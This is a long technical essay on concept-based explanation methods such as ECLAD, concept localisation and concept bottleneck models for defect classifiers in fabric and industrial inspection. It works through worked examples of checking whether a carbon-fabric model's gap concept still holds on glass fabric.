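- representation correctness = −(mean distance of the aligned concepts), where 0 is perfect
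- importance correctness = (mean |score| of aligned concepts − mean |score| of the others) / (highest |score|), where values near 1 are best

The group preferred distance to overlap because of cases like the CO dataset. One network trained on it had a concept that marked the opening on the right of the C, where the O would continue. This concept doesn't overlap with the letter, but it marks what distinguishes the two classes. The case is relevant to fabric because a gap is also a place where something is missing.

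On one network trained on AB, ECLAD produced separate concepts for the A, the B and the plus sign, and gave the plus sign a score near zero. ACE found the B and the plus sign but not the A. ConceptShap found the B twice but not the A or the plus sign. A network can solve this task by detecting only the B, so ConceptShap may have kept a concept that was sufficient for the prediction and dropped the others.

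The paper plots its combined results for AB, CO and photographs of leather from MVTec AD, a public set of industrial images. ECLAD located the relevant elements about as well as ACE, and both did consistently better than ConceptShap. ACE had an advantage when the relevant element had a clear edge, as in the leather images, and ECLAD had an advantage when it didn't. ECLAD's importance scores separated relevant from irrelevant concepts better than the other methods' scores did. According to the paper's summary, this was true in all experiments, but according to the detailed results, it was true for most combinations of dataset and network. The second claim is safer to quote, and without a table of numbers it is hard to tell how large the advantage was.

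Representation correctness is also limited because it averages only over aligned concepts, so a method that misses the letter A entirely loses no points. For a plant this may be the worst kind of error, because a missing concept looks the same as a cue the network never learned. The same people designed ECLAD and the test, and the images for checking the maps came from the same generator as the training images. The results are good evidence that ECLAD finds learned patterns in familiar images, but none of the networks was tested on an unfamiliar texture.

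### How the settings change the concepts

The group also varied the settings of ECLAD, mostly on the ABplus dataset. With only an early layer, the concepts were edges and colours. With only a late layer, the plus sign and the star disappeared, and the remaining concepts spread beyond the outlines of the letters in a halo. With two or three layers, ECLAD still merged the letter A with an X. With four or more, it separated them, and the halo around the B shrank as the group added layers. The method of enlarging the maps mainly affected the borders of the masks.

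With five centroids, the X, the plus sign and the star ended up in one concept, but with ten they separated. With 20 or 50, the letter B split into pieces, such as its centre and its surroundings, although the pieces kept high scores.

In carbon fabric, too few centroids might group gaps with the ordinary dark spots between threads as one concept, and too many might split a gap into separate concepts for its core and rim. If an engineer then looks only for the core concept on glass fabric, a gap that matches only the rim concept will look undetected. Repeating the extraction with different numbers of centroids would show whether a finding depends on that number.

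### Three industrial classifiers

In the 2023 paper, Posada-Moreno and colleagues applied the faster variant to three DenseNet121 classifiers, one each for glass-fibre textiles, carbon fibre and solar panels. They extracted each classifier's concepts from the dataset they had trained it on, and compared the highest-scoring concepts with the cues that human experts use.

For the glass-fibre model, the group shrank the images from 4288 by 2848 pixels to 512 by 512 and extracted 20 concepts. Five corresponded to punctures, broken threads, missing binding threads, binding threads 11 mm apart and binding threads 22 mm apart. The other 15 had scores below 0.01.

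In the binding concepts, the thread looks the same at either spacing, so a descriptor that covered only the thread could not separate the two spacings. The later layers must have contributed information about the surroundings. A concept can therefore depend on an arrangement that extends well beyond the marked pixels, and a new weave could change that arrangement even if the thread stayed the same.

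The group extracted ten concepts from the carbon-fibre model. Two high-scoring concepts corresponded to folds running in different directions, and the gap concept came third with a score of 0.14. The remaining concepts scored below 0.3 according to the text and below 0.03 according to a figure caption. Both could be true. If the 0.03 limit is right, the gap concept scored more than four times as high as any of the rest. If only the 0.3 limit holds, another concept may have scored close to 0.14, which would make it much less clear that gaps stand out from the background.

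Posada-Moreno and colleagues concluded that the network uses gaps as a key cue. The score of 0.14 is weak support for this, because the effect of area lowers the score for gaps and the paper doesn't report how many pixels each concept covers. Gaps could be a strong cue with a small area or a weak cue. The network's perfect accuracy on the test set suggests that it uses something that occurs with gaps, which could be the gaps themselves or another cue in the same patches.

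The caption also describes the gap concept more broadly than the text, as gaps or the darker regions where fibres cross. Defect-free plain weave also has dark spots at its crossings, which might explain some of the gaps that the group reported in patches labelled "normal". This could be checked by marking the gaps in a sample of patches by hand and measuring how much of the concept's area falls on them. The published case doesn't include this measurement, but it would be worth doing before any move to glass, since a concept that already includes ordinary crossings on carbon would probably mark many more of them on a coarser weave.

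The solar-panel dataset has 5,000 images that simulate an aerial inspection of a large solar plant. Its four classes are broken panels, missing panels, foreign objects on panels and sound panels. Three of the ten concepts stood out, and they matched the three kinds of fault. The concept for foreign objects scored 0.28, while the unnamed concepts all scored below 0.04. No leading concept matched sound panels, so the network may classify a panel as sound when it detects no sign of a fault, which would be risky on a new type of panel.

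Posada-Moreno and colleagues got a different result in an earlier case in the ECLAD paper, where a DenseNet121 sorted metal castings into "OK" and "defective". The strongest concept covered pinholes, scratches and deformed edges together. The next strongest, with a score of 0.49, marked the well-formed inner edges of sound parts, and the background concept scored 0. Because there were only two classes, the network could sort the castings without separating the kinds of defect. A combined concept like this is unreliable for checking whether the network's cues stay valid on a new material. If the network still represented pinholes on a new alloy but no longer represented scratches, the concept would still appear on defective parts, and an engineer who checked only for its presence would miss the change.

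All of these maps come from images with the same source as the training images. The researchers did not apply any of the models to another material, supplier, machine or camera. The glass-fibre model has its own centroids, so its success is not evidence that the carbon model's gap concept would carry over to another material. The experts also knew the classes when they judged the industrial maps by eye. The ECLAD paper warns that visual inspection invites confirmation bias, and it introduced the generated datasets partly for that reason.

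### Other ways to locate a concept

Concept localisation predates ECLAD. In *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) started from cues that people had labelled. For each cue, they trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to separate images with the cue from images without it. They moved a black square, 30 pixels wide, across the image in steps of ten pixels and recorded how the classifier's score changed. The map shows where covering the image lowered the score most. A version that needs less computation uses gradients instead of the square.

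On generated images of geometric shapes with ten labelled concepts, the maps from the moving square covered an average of 68% of the labelled area in the best case, compared with 38% and 36% for two gradient versions. The best overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was only 26%. Each map included only the top 2% of pixels, which limits the overlap for larger shapes.

Their maps of portraits showed that a concept's name can be misleading. The concept trained on "sideburns" marked beards in general, apparently because the network was classifying gender, which doesn't require distinguishing styles of facial hair. The concept for baldness often responded to hats.

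An engineer could train such a concept on carbon patches with labelled gaps and then apply it to glass. Retraining it on glass would not show whether the carbon concept is still present, because the new linear classifier might find a different pattern that goes with gaps in glass. On dark fabric, the black square might look like a large gap, so a piece of defect-free weave would be a better cover.

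Two other methods fall between these approaches. *CRAFT* extracts concepts without labels, as ECLAD does, and draws a map for each one. Visual-TCAV, from 2024, uses labelled examples, makes its map by weighting the network's activation maps, and estimates how much each concept contributes to a class score. *Concept extraction for time series*, by Holzapfel, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe, adapts ECLAD's descriptors and clustering to networks that classify sequences of measurements.

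More recent work on industrial images builds the concepts into the network. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) trained networks that first predict named concepts, such as "hole" or "dark interior", and then compute the final label only from those predictions. A vision-language model proposed concepts from a 5% sample of the images, reduced them to fewer than fifty, and labelled every image with them. The researchers checked this procedure against manual labels, which seems necessary because, as they point out, vision-language models have seen few defective industrial parts in training.

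A concept bottleneck doesn't produce heat maps, so the group added a second part made of two networks of the same design. One learns the inspection task, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's activations on defect-free items only. The system marks an anomaly where their activations differ, so the heat map shows the anomaly as a whole. If the system predicts both "hole" and "uneven tone", the map doesn't show which marked region belongs to which concept, whereas ECLAD gives each concept its own mask.

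This design lets an inspector who disputes a prediction correct a concept, for instance by setting "hole" to absent, and see how the label changes. However, the heat map would be less reliable on a new material. The second network has learned only from sound items of the old material, so the two networks may well disagree all over an unfamiliar weave, including where it is sound. A plant that already has a classifier would also have to train a new one to get the bottleneck, while ECLAD can examine the network already in use.

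## What a located concept on a new material does and does not show

Applying the carbon model's stored centroids to a photograph of glass fabric always produces a map, because ECLAD's rule assigns every pixel to a carbon concept, even when none fits. Posada-Moreno and colleagues proposed such maps for checking predictions on other textiles, but this works only if a concept marked on glass means the same as it does on carbon, which the rule cannot ensure.

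### Two wrong marks in an invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each descriptor has only two values and that clustering on carbon gave three centroids: gap at (4, 0), fold at (0, 4) and plain weave at (0, 0). On a new material, a pixel of sound cloth has the descriptor (9, 3). It is 5.8 from gap, 9.1 from fold and 9.5 from plain weave, so ECLAD marks it as gap. Another pixel, in a real gap, has the descriptor (1.5, 1). It is 2.7 from gap, 3.4 from fold and 1.8 from plain weave, so ECLAD marks it as plain weave. The map is wrong in both places, and nothing on it looks unusual.

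The squared distance from a descriptor d to a centroid γ_j is ‖d‖² − 2 d · γ_j + ‖γ_j‖². The first term is the same for every centroid, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value of

d · γ_j − ½‖γ_j‖²

In the example, this is 4d_1 − 8 for gap, 4d_2 − 8 for fold and 0 for plain weave. ECLAD marks a pixel as plain weave only if both of its numbers are below 2. It marks every other pixel as gap or fold, however far away it is. A coarse or glossy cloth that makes the filters respond strongly would therefore seem full of defects, and a faint one would seem sound. A real model also has unnamed background concepts, and pixels from an unfamiliar cloth may be assigned to one of those instead, which would look reassuring for no good reason.

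The missed gap could be a weaker version of a carbon gap. A pixel at (3, 2) is 2.2 from the gap centroid and 3.6 from each of the others, so ECLAD marks it correctly. Halving both coordinates gives (1.5, 1), the pixel ECLAD gets wrong. A pale fabric whose gaps have half the contrast might have roughly this effect, although activations in a real network don't scale exactly with contrast.

An example in the ECLAD paper has the same problem. Posada-Moreno and colleagues imagine a metal casting with dark edges and an unusual shiny patch. The classifier calls it defective because of the patch, but a person looking at the result blames the edges. Posada-Moreno and colleagues use this example to argue that engineers need to know where each concept is in the image. But if no casting in the training data had a shiny patch, ECLAD would assign the patch to one of its existing concepts, and the person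 could be misled again.

### What a distance limit can repair

The engineer can reject pixels that are too far from every centroid, but this can only remove marks. Suppose 99% of carbon pixels lie within 2.5 of their nearest centroid, and the engineer uses 2.5 as the limit. The sound pixel at (9, 3) is 5.8 from the nearest centroid, so it correctly becomes "unknown". The gap pixel at (1.5, 1) is only 1.8 from plain weave, so it stays plain weave. A limit of 1.5 would reject it, along with more of the ordinary carbon pixels, but would still not mark it as a gap.

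The distance limit can also remove good marks. Suppose every descriptor has a third number, which is 0 everywhere on carbon and 6 everywhere on the new cloth because the new cloth is brighter. Every pixel on the new cloth is then at least 6 away from every old centroid, so the limit rejects the whole image. But the third number adds 36 to every squared distance, which doesn't change their order, so the gap marks may be as good as they were on carbon.

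An engineer could correct for such a shift by subtracting the average descriptor of defect-free cloth of the new material and adding that of defect-free carbon. This needs only defect-free samples, which are easy to get. However, the network's later layers still receive the uncorrected activations. "Detected" here means that the network represents a gap as it did on carbon. A gap that appears on the map only after the correction does not meet this definition, although the network does separate it from the surrounding cloth.

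It therefore makes sense to store the distances as well as the marks. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that also matches each image feature to its most similar concept. Even among its correct predictions, the evidence for the chosen class was weaker when something covered 40% to 60% of the object, with the average gap between the two highest class scores falling to 0.377 from 0.715 for fully visible objects. They also warn that when the data shift, explanations taken from a network's internal representation become unreliable along with its predictions.

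### Why descriptors move when the defect looks the same

A gap in glass could match a gap in carbon pixel for pixel and still have a different descriptor, because the descriptor also covers the surrounding cloth. Of the 928 numbers per pixel, 544 come from the two coarsest grids, where a cell that contains a gap mostly covers fabric. Each value also depends on an area wider than its own cell, because every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before.

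Many small changes can add up to a large distance. Suppose the new texture shifts each of the 544 coarse values by 0.1 and leaves the 384 fine values unchanged. The descriptor then moves by √(544 × 0.1²), or about 2.3. A gap that differs from plain weave by 0.1 in each of the 384 fine values would move it by only about 2.0, less than the texture does. Whether the mark changes depends on the direction of the shift, as the example with the third number showed.

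The engineer can't simply leave the surroundings out. *ConceptSeg-R1* (2026), a paper on marking concepts in images, classifies industrial anomalies as context-dependent because their appearance alone is not enough to identify them and their definition depends on manufacturing conditions and requirements. In an open weave, for example, only the regular pattern around a hole distinguishes it from a gap. Descriptors from early layers alone would probably vary less across materials, but they would lose this distinction.

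The influence of the surroundings also weakens a conclusion about folds in the carbon case. Posada-Moreno and colleagues inferred from the masks that the model used the centre of the fold and not the brightness of the region, and took this as a sign of how well it would generalise. The masks do mark the centres of folds, but every fold in the data was in the same dark fabric, so their position can't show whether the pattern depends on the fold's shape, its brightness or the carbon weave beside it. The random brightness changes during training make shape more plausible, but a fold in a pale fabric would be a better test.

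### Evidence that concepts depend on pixels elsewhere

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of dependence in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the label. It first used generated images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of each other, so a network had no reason to look at one to identify another.

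Their first measure, locality leakage, is the average over all k concepts of

max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|

where g_j is the network's prediction for concept j, between 0 and 1, and x′ may differ from the image x only outside the region of that concept. A search algorithm looked for the most damaging changes. Although every network had perfect accuracy, leakage was at least 0.4 in all of them, and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Depth seemed to be the main cause, because leakage in the seven-layer networks was still 1.0 when the researchers held the number of weights or the size of the visible area constant. Two common changes to training, weight decay and training on adversarial images, could not bring leakage below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

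This is a worst case, and a new fabric is not designed to fool the network. A second measure compared only dataset images with the same value for the concept and took the largest difference in their predictions. For the generated images with eight shapes, it fell to 0.06 once training included half of the possible combinations of concepts. For photographs of birds and of everyday scenes, it fell to 0.14. A new textile lies somewhere between the worst case and the dataset images, since it is neither an attack nor a combination from the training data. The effect of varied training images suggests that a network trained on gaps in several fabrics would have a steadier gap concept than one trained on a single weave.

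In a third test, Raman and colleagues covered parts of the photographs. Blacking out the part of a bird that a concept referred to changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. A network could still predict the colour of a tail after the tail was blacked out, apparently from the head or body. For everyday scenes, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095, so location mattered more there. The results held when the masks were the average colour of the images, so the black patches are less likely to have caused them.

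Correlated concepts make such substitution easy, and a theorem in the paper bounds the resulting error. Suppose a network already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s values of these concepts each determine a further concept with probability at least 1 − α. If each value occurs in at least a share β of images, a predictor that uses only the other concepts can have an error of at most α + (1 − β)^s. With α = 0.02, β = 0.5 and s = 5, that is about 5%. The second term shrinks this fast only if the values occur independently, since five signs that always appear together are no more informative than one. In fabric, bunched threads and a slight bend might together predict a gap well enough for a network to detect it without using the dark line.

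The training labels also affect which region a network uses. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared the peak of each concept's activation with marked body parts in bird photographs. When all images of a species shared one list of concepts, the networks predicted concepts for the body, wings and tail mainly from the head, which identifies the species well. The rate of hits on the head was 4.4 times the rate on the body. Labelling each image separately gave more balanced results. The carbon model is closer to the shared-list case because it had only one class label per patch.

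Models that get their concept labels from other AI models have similar trouble. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* that these models often attend to unrelated regions, and they propose training each concept to match similar local regions. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The raw score was poor at detecting whether a concept was present. Detection improved considerably when the researchers split the score into a part from the object and a part from the context, then used only the object part.

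These experiments test concepts that a network was trained to predict, whereas ECLAD finds its concepts by clustering after training. The experiments make it more plausible that ECLAD's concepts depend on distant pixels, but they do not measure this. An engineer could measure it by cutting a gap out of a carbon photograph, pasting it into a photograph of defect-free glass fabric and checking whether ECLAD still marks the gap. Pasting in defect-free carbon the same way would show whether the pasted edges alone produce a mark.

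### A localisation check for new samples

A reliable check needs a comparison with the old material, which four sets of photographs would provide: carbon from stacks not used in training or clustering, the same pieces of carbon photographed in the new set-up, defect-free glass fabric, and glass fabric with defects. The second set takes little extra work and separates the effects of the material from those of the camera set-up. If the masks already fail on carbon under the new lamp, replacing the glass would not help.

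The engineer first sets a distance limit for each concept, which is the distance that 99% of the held-out carbon pixels ECLAD assigns to that concept stay within. A single limit for all concepts would mostly reflect plain weave, which has by far the most pixels. In further carbon images, about 1% of pixels should exceed their limits. If 40% of the pixels in sound glass exceed theirs, most of the map may be meaningless, or the whole cloth may have shifted in a harmless direction, and the engineer can't tell which from the distances alone.

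An expert can check the masks by outlining the gaps in the photographs. The expert should do this without having seen the masks, using a description of the cue that the engineer fixed in advance. The usual measure of agreement between mask and outline is their overlap, the shared area divided by the combined area. This measure is strict for thin cues. A mask of the right width that lies one pixel to the side of a three-pixel gap has an overlap of only 0.5, and for a one-pixel gap it has none. Errors of this size are likely, since even the finest grid in the carbon model has cells four pixels wide. *ConceptScope* (2025) illustrates the difficulty on 2,000 photographs of ordinary scenes. Its concept masks scored 0.399 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.302 and 0.098 for two alternatives, and they did particularly well on large regions such as lakes.

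For gaps, a more useful measure is the number of outlined regions the mask misses, for example those where it covers less than a tenth of the area. Marks on sound samples also have to be counted, because a mask that covers the whole image misses no regions. Having two experts outline some of the same gaps would show how much agreement is realistic. If their outlines overlap by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.5 between mask and outline is a good result.

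Suppose the gap mask misses 35 of 100 outlined gaps in glass. If it missed 8 of 100 in the held-out carbon, the move to glass has damaged the concept, but if it missed 30, the concept was already poor and the move has changed little. Nobody has published this rate for the carbon model, so the second case can't be ruled out. According to *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025), the score of a concept mask depends both on the data used to define the concept and on how well the network encodes it, so a low score on glass, taken alone, could come from either. Marks on sound cloth need the same comparison, since the gap concept may already include ordinary thread crossings in carbon.

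In the last step, the engineer clusters the glass descriptors from scratch, using the same network, and compares each new centroid with the old ones. If a new cluster covers the outlined gaps but its centroid lies beyond the old limits, the network separates gaps in glass from the rest of the cloth by a different pattern. The old gap cue is then not detected, but the network still contains the information, and retraining the last layer may be enough to use it. New clusters may also match punctures or binding threads, for which the carbon model has no concepts.

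If no new cluster matches the gaps, that is weak evidence that the network cannot represent them. K-means reduces the total squared distance between pixels and their centroids, and gaps have few pixels. Suppose gaps make up 1% of the pixels and lie at a distance of 4 from their present centroid. Giving them their own centroid lowers the average squared distance by at most 0.01 × 4² = 0.16. If the remaining 99% fall into two slightly different textures, each 0.5 from their shared centroid, separating those lowers it by about 0.25, so K-means would split the background first. More centroids would help, as would clustering only the pixels that exceed a limit or lie inside the expert's outlines. The outlines are important because a pixel like (1.5, 1) never exceeds a limit.

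A gap mask that passes this check supports only the claim that the network detects gaps in glass.

### Measuring shift one concept at a time

Outlining defects takes time, and a plant may want a warning before anyone has done it. Several methods compare whole batches of old and new images and report which concepts differ, using few or no labels on the new material.

In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) introduced Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection, which they believed to be the first explainable shift detector. It needs a network trained on the old data to predict labelled concepts. For each concept, a statistical test compares the network's predictions on old and new images. The test statistic, t_i, is larger when the two sets of predictions differ more. A concept's shift score is its t_i divided by the sum of the statistics for all concepts. The method reports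 a shift if at least one concept differs significantly.

The researchers simulated several kinds of shift in two sets of generated images, one of flat white shapes and one of coloured solids. They tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images and averaged the detection results over 100 runs. The method found changes in the size and position of shapes that a detector based on class predictions mostly missed, and it ranked the right concepts highest. The class-based detector missed these changes because a classifier trained to recognise shapes may discard information about their size.

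For the same reason, though, such a change might not harm the classifier. Wijaya and colleagues measured how often the method detected a shift, but did not relate its scores to any loss of task accuracy. The shift score is also a share of the total, so one concept can score 0.8 even if every statistic is tiny. The engineer therefore needs the statistics themselves as well.

Text-to-concept monitoring needs no concept labels. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) trained a linear layer to convert a network's representation of an image into the one that CLIP would produce. CLIP represents text in the same space, so an engineer can type a phrase and measure its similarity to each image. For "indoors", the similarities were significantly higher on ObjectNet, whose photographs come from people's homes, than on ImageNet, a large collection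 of photographs. They suggest keeping a list of such concepts and flagging any whose similarities change.

This was a demonstration with one concept and a known answer, and the group did not compare the size of the shift with a loss of accuracy. In a separate test on 28 labelled attributes, similarity ranked an image with the attribute above one without it about 80% of the time. Gaps in fabric would probably be harder, because the method gives one value for the whole image and a gap fills very little of it. CLIP also may not connect the phrase "gap in a plain weave" with the right pattern. The linear layer could also become less accurate on a new material, and a change in similarity would then come from that layer.

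Roberts, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, use a classifier that predicts whether an image comes from before or after a change. Much like the fresh clustering described above, their method extracts ten concepts from the earlier images and ten from the later ones. They then count how often each concept matters most to the classifier's prediction. They tested the method on two streams of 500 images each, one of food and one of wolves and foxes, and ran each stream 50 times with different classes appearing or disappearing.

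On the food images, the before-and-after classifier was right 81.5% of the time, and a simple rule using only the most important concept was right 78.8%. Some errors were unavoidable because some classes appeared in both periods. In a wolf and fox example, the method correctly picked out parts of the animals that occurred in only one period. But the concepts identify what distinguishes the two periods, and the experiment included no deployed classifier whose accuracy could have fallen. On carbon and glass, thread brightness would probably separate the materials almost perfectly, so the method might not pick out gaps. Restricting it to patches with outlined gaps would make the comparison more relevant, but brightness could still be the main difference it finds.

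The most recent of these methods compares activations directly. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) averaged the last-layer activations of 100 images and scaled the result to add up to one, which gave a "blueprint" Q. They scaled the activations of each test image in the same way to get P, and measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k))

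The sum runs over the activations k, and the result is zero if the two patterns are identical. With a blueprint of Indian roads, images of Turkish roads had consistently higher values than held-out images of Indian roads. With a blueprint of sleeping cats, sleeping and standing cats had almost the same values, so the method missed a change within the class that any person would notice.

The held-out Indian images are a good baseline, but the Indian and Turkish images came from separate public datasets, so cameras and image selection may explain part of the difference. Ponde and colleagues did not test whether the networks made more errors on Turkish roads, and they call their findings indicative. Scaling the activations also hides changes in strength. A pixel at (3, 2) and one at (1.5, 1) both become (0.6, 0.4), so their divergence is zero, although ECLAD marks one as a gap and the other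 as plain weave. If gaps in glass produced the same activation pattern as gaps in carbon but at half the strength, the measured shift would be zero.

None of the four studies shows how large a shift has to be before errors increase. A plant could work this out from its own records, but it would need the shift scores and later error rates for several past changes of material, because a single change would provide only one data point.

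## Whether the prediction still uses the cue

If the carbon model's gap mask works as well on glass fabric as on carbon, the network detects gaps in glass, but its predictions could still depend on something else in the same patches. To find out, an engineer has to change the gap and see whether the class scores change.

### Why comparing patches is not enough

Comparing existing patches would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether the network uses the gap itself. Patches with a gap mask could get higher "gap" scores than patches without one because the network uses the threads that usually bunch up beside a gap, or chalk marks that inspectors may have put there. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON Decomposition*, criticise common audits of neural networks for this reason. These audits check, one concept at a time, whether a layer's activations reveal the concept, so they also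 flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome.

An edit avoids the problem because a trained network always gives the same output for the same image. If the engineer changes only the gap, any change in the scores comes from that edit. *Representation Is Not Reliance* combines both kinds of evidence. The internal patterns for a shortcut predicted the label only while the shortcut held in the data, and the model's use of the shortcut changed when the researchers weakened the image regions that carried these patterns. ECLAD's importance scores are weaker evidence because they rely on gradients, which describe only the effect of very small changes to the image.

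### A removal test on both materials

Wang and Lu define the effect of cue q in image x as

Δ_q(x) = z_c(x) − z_c(x∖q)

where x∖q is the same image with the cue removed and z_c is the logit of class c. They take c to be the class that the network predicts for the original image. For a move to glass, the engineer should fix c as "gap" instead. When the classifier misses a gap, it predicts "normal", and the formula would then measure how far the gap supports "normal", which is probably a negative number. Wang and Lu drop every image whose effect is below 0.5, since they want to follow cues that matter. On glass, the same rule would drop many of the missed gaps.

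Logits show the effect of removing a cue better than softmax shares, which hardly change when one share is close to 1. If the logits are 8 for "gap" and 1 for each of the two other classes, the share for "gap" is 0.998. If removing a cue lowers the "gap" logit to 5, the share is still 0.965.

The test needs patches that contain a gap, from both materials, each in three versions. The first is the original. In the second, an editing tool replaces the gap with undamaged weave. In the third, the same tool leaves the gap alone and replaces an equal area of undamaged weave with more undamaged weave, which shows how much the editing itself changes the scores. The logits in this table are invented.

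| Version of the patch | Carbon, "gap" | Carbon, "normal" | Glass, "gap" | Glass, "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with gap | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Gap replaced by sound weave | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Harmless edit, gap still there | 7.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Removing the gap lowers the "gap" score by 6.0 on carbon and 1.5 on glass, and changes the prediction to "normal" on both. On glass, the new prediction may come from the editing itself rather than the missing gap, because the harmless edit also changes the prediction to "normal" while leaving the gap in place. That edit lowers the score by 1.1 on glass but only 0.2 on carbon. Subtracting these control values leaves an effect of 5.8 on carbon and 0.4 on glass. The subtraction assumes that editing does the same damage inside a gap as beside it, so the true effect on glass may well be zero.

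The network's last step computes each logit as w · h + b, so the effect of the gap on its logit equals w_gap · (h_with − h_without). The weights are the same for both materials, so if the effect is smaller on glass than on carbon, removing the gap must change h less on glass, or change it in a direction that barely affects the gap logit.

The result is different when other evidence outweighs the gap. In the earlier example of a coarse new cloth, the gap has a sizeable effect of 3 points, but the prediction is "normal" with or without it. New weights in the last layer might be enough to correct this, whereas a gap that hardly changes h needs a repair at an earlier stage, perhaps in the lighting.

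The effect varies between patches, so a single patch proves little. If the corrected effect on glass has a standard deviation of 2 points between patches, the standard error of the mean over 25 patches is 2/√25 = 0.4, and a mean of 0.4 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 1.2. With 400 patches, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.6. An engineer rarely needs that many, because an effect of 0.6 would be as worrying as none, and 25 patches are enough to distinguish either from the 5.8 on carbon. The patches should come from many pieces of cloth. The engineer should also sort the results by gap width, because an average effect of 1.5 could come from a strong response to wide gaps and no response to narrow ones.

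### Making the edited images

With fabric, the engineer can sometimes avoid digital editing. They photograph a defect-free patch, push two threads apart with a needle, and photograph it again without moving anything else. For the control, they touch the cloth with the needle but leave the threads where they are. These images have no editing artefacts, but a needle may bunch the threads differently from a loom, so the plant should check that gaps made this way get about the same scores as gaps from production.

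The usual way to remove an existing gap from an image is inpainting, in which a program fills a marked area with matching texture. This is fairly easy on a regular weave, because the program can copy the same part of the pattern from a few threads away. On curved or glossy cloth, the copied patch may be too bright or too dark, and the network may respond to the patch's edge.

A third option is to use a program that synthesises defects. It can draw gaps on glass before the plant has collected any real ones, which helps when defects are scarce. But a program that learned from photographs of gaps in carbon will tend to draw dark lines. The classifier may respond well to these and still miss the real gaps, which are bright if the plant uses a light table. Synthetic gaps can therefore test how the classifier would treat a carbon-like gap on glass, but the plant needs real gaps to check whether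 they look like that.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) raises two objections to deletion tests. It is often unclear whether a deletion has removed the concept completely and left others intact. The edited image may also be unlike any of the network's training images, which can make the network behave unpredictably. These objections concern tests of explanations, but both also apply to editing a gap out of an image of cloth. A faint dark trace left by the editing tool makes the gap's effect look too small. A fill that is too smooth can raise or lower the score, for instance because it resembles the ridge of a fold.

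The control edit addresses part of this problem if it matches the gap's shape as well as its area. A gap 3 pixels wide and 140 long covers 420 pixels and has a border of 286 pixels, while a block of 20 by 21 pixels covers the same area with a border of 82. If the damage comes from seams along the border, a compact control would not reproduce most of it.

Wang and Lu's results suggest how much the method of removing a cue can affect predictions. They made a reference version of each image without the cue, using the compositing procedure that produced the dataset. They also removed the cue directly from the test images and measured how far the resulting predictions were from those for the reference versions. Although both versions lacked the cue, this distance was 36% of the distance between the unedited and reference predictions on Waterbirds, and 41% on UrbanCars. Wang and Lu conclude that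 removing a cue from the image differs from undoing its influence inside the network. But their reference is also an image without the cue, so the remaining distance seems more likely to come from a difference between the two edits.

### Adding the cue, and moving it between materials

A small removal effect can also have a harmless cause. Suppose the "gap" score is 2 for sound cloth, 7 for a gap alone, 7 for bunched threads alone and 8 for both together. Removing the gap from a patch that has both lowers the score by 1 point, while adding a gap to sound cloth raises it by 5. The network uses the gap, but the bunched threads keep the score high without it, so the engineer should test both removing and adding the cue.

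Kauffmann and colleagues ran an adding test on a classifier for eight kinds of truck, built on the image-and-text model CLIP. Their heat maps had suggested that CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a printed logo in the corner. When they put a logo on every test image, the classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while a conventionally trained network's fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. They then took an early layer of CLIP and removed the activation maps that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the images with logos rose to 85.0%. These two interventions are direct evidence that CLIP used the logo, which the heat maps had only suggested.

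Moving gaps between materials can show why an effect has shrunk. Suppose a carbon gap added to carbon raises the "gap" score by 6.0, and a glass gap added to glass raises it by 1.5. If pasting a carbon gap into glass raises the score by 5.5, the glass surroundings hardly interfere, and the loss comes from how gaps in glass look. A darker table or a different lamp may fix that. If the pasted gap raises the score by only 2.0, the surroundings weaken the response even to a familiar gap, and the network probably needs retraining. The control is a strip of defect-free carbon pasted into glass.

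A classifier often relies on a cue only partly, and the training data influence how much. In the clothing test from *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the network mostly used the garment when a background or colour shortcut was only weakly correlated with the label in training. When the correlation was stronger, the garment and the shortcut mattered about equally, and when it was very strong, the shortcut dominated. By the same logic, chalk marks beside half of the gaps in a training set may do little harm, but marks beside nearly all of them could replace the gap as the main cue.

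### Following the cue through the layers

An engineer can also remove the cue inside the network, as Wang and Lu did with the activation replacements described earlier. They replaced activations at 17 points in a convolutional network and 13 in a vision transformer, and calculated two measures at each point l.

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes:

W_l = (z_c(x) − z_c after replacement at l) / (z_c(x) − z_c(x∖q))

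For the carbon patch in the table, the logit is 8.0 with the gap and 2.0 without it. If replacing the activations at an early layer gives 3.2, then W is 4.8/6.0 = 0.8, so the replacement has removed most of the gap's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 7.4, W is 0.1, because the information about the gap has by then spread to other activations, which the replacement does not change.

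Locality, L_l, measures this spread. Wang and Lu take the size of the difference between the activations with and without the cue at every position. They then divide the sum of the differences at the cue's position by the sum for the whole layer. If the layer's total is 10 and the gap's cells account for 7, locality is 0.7.

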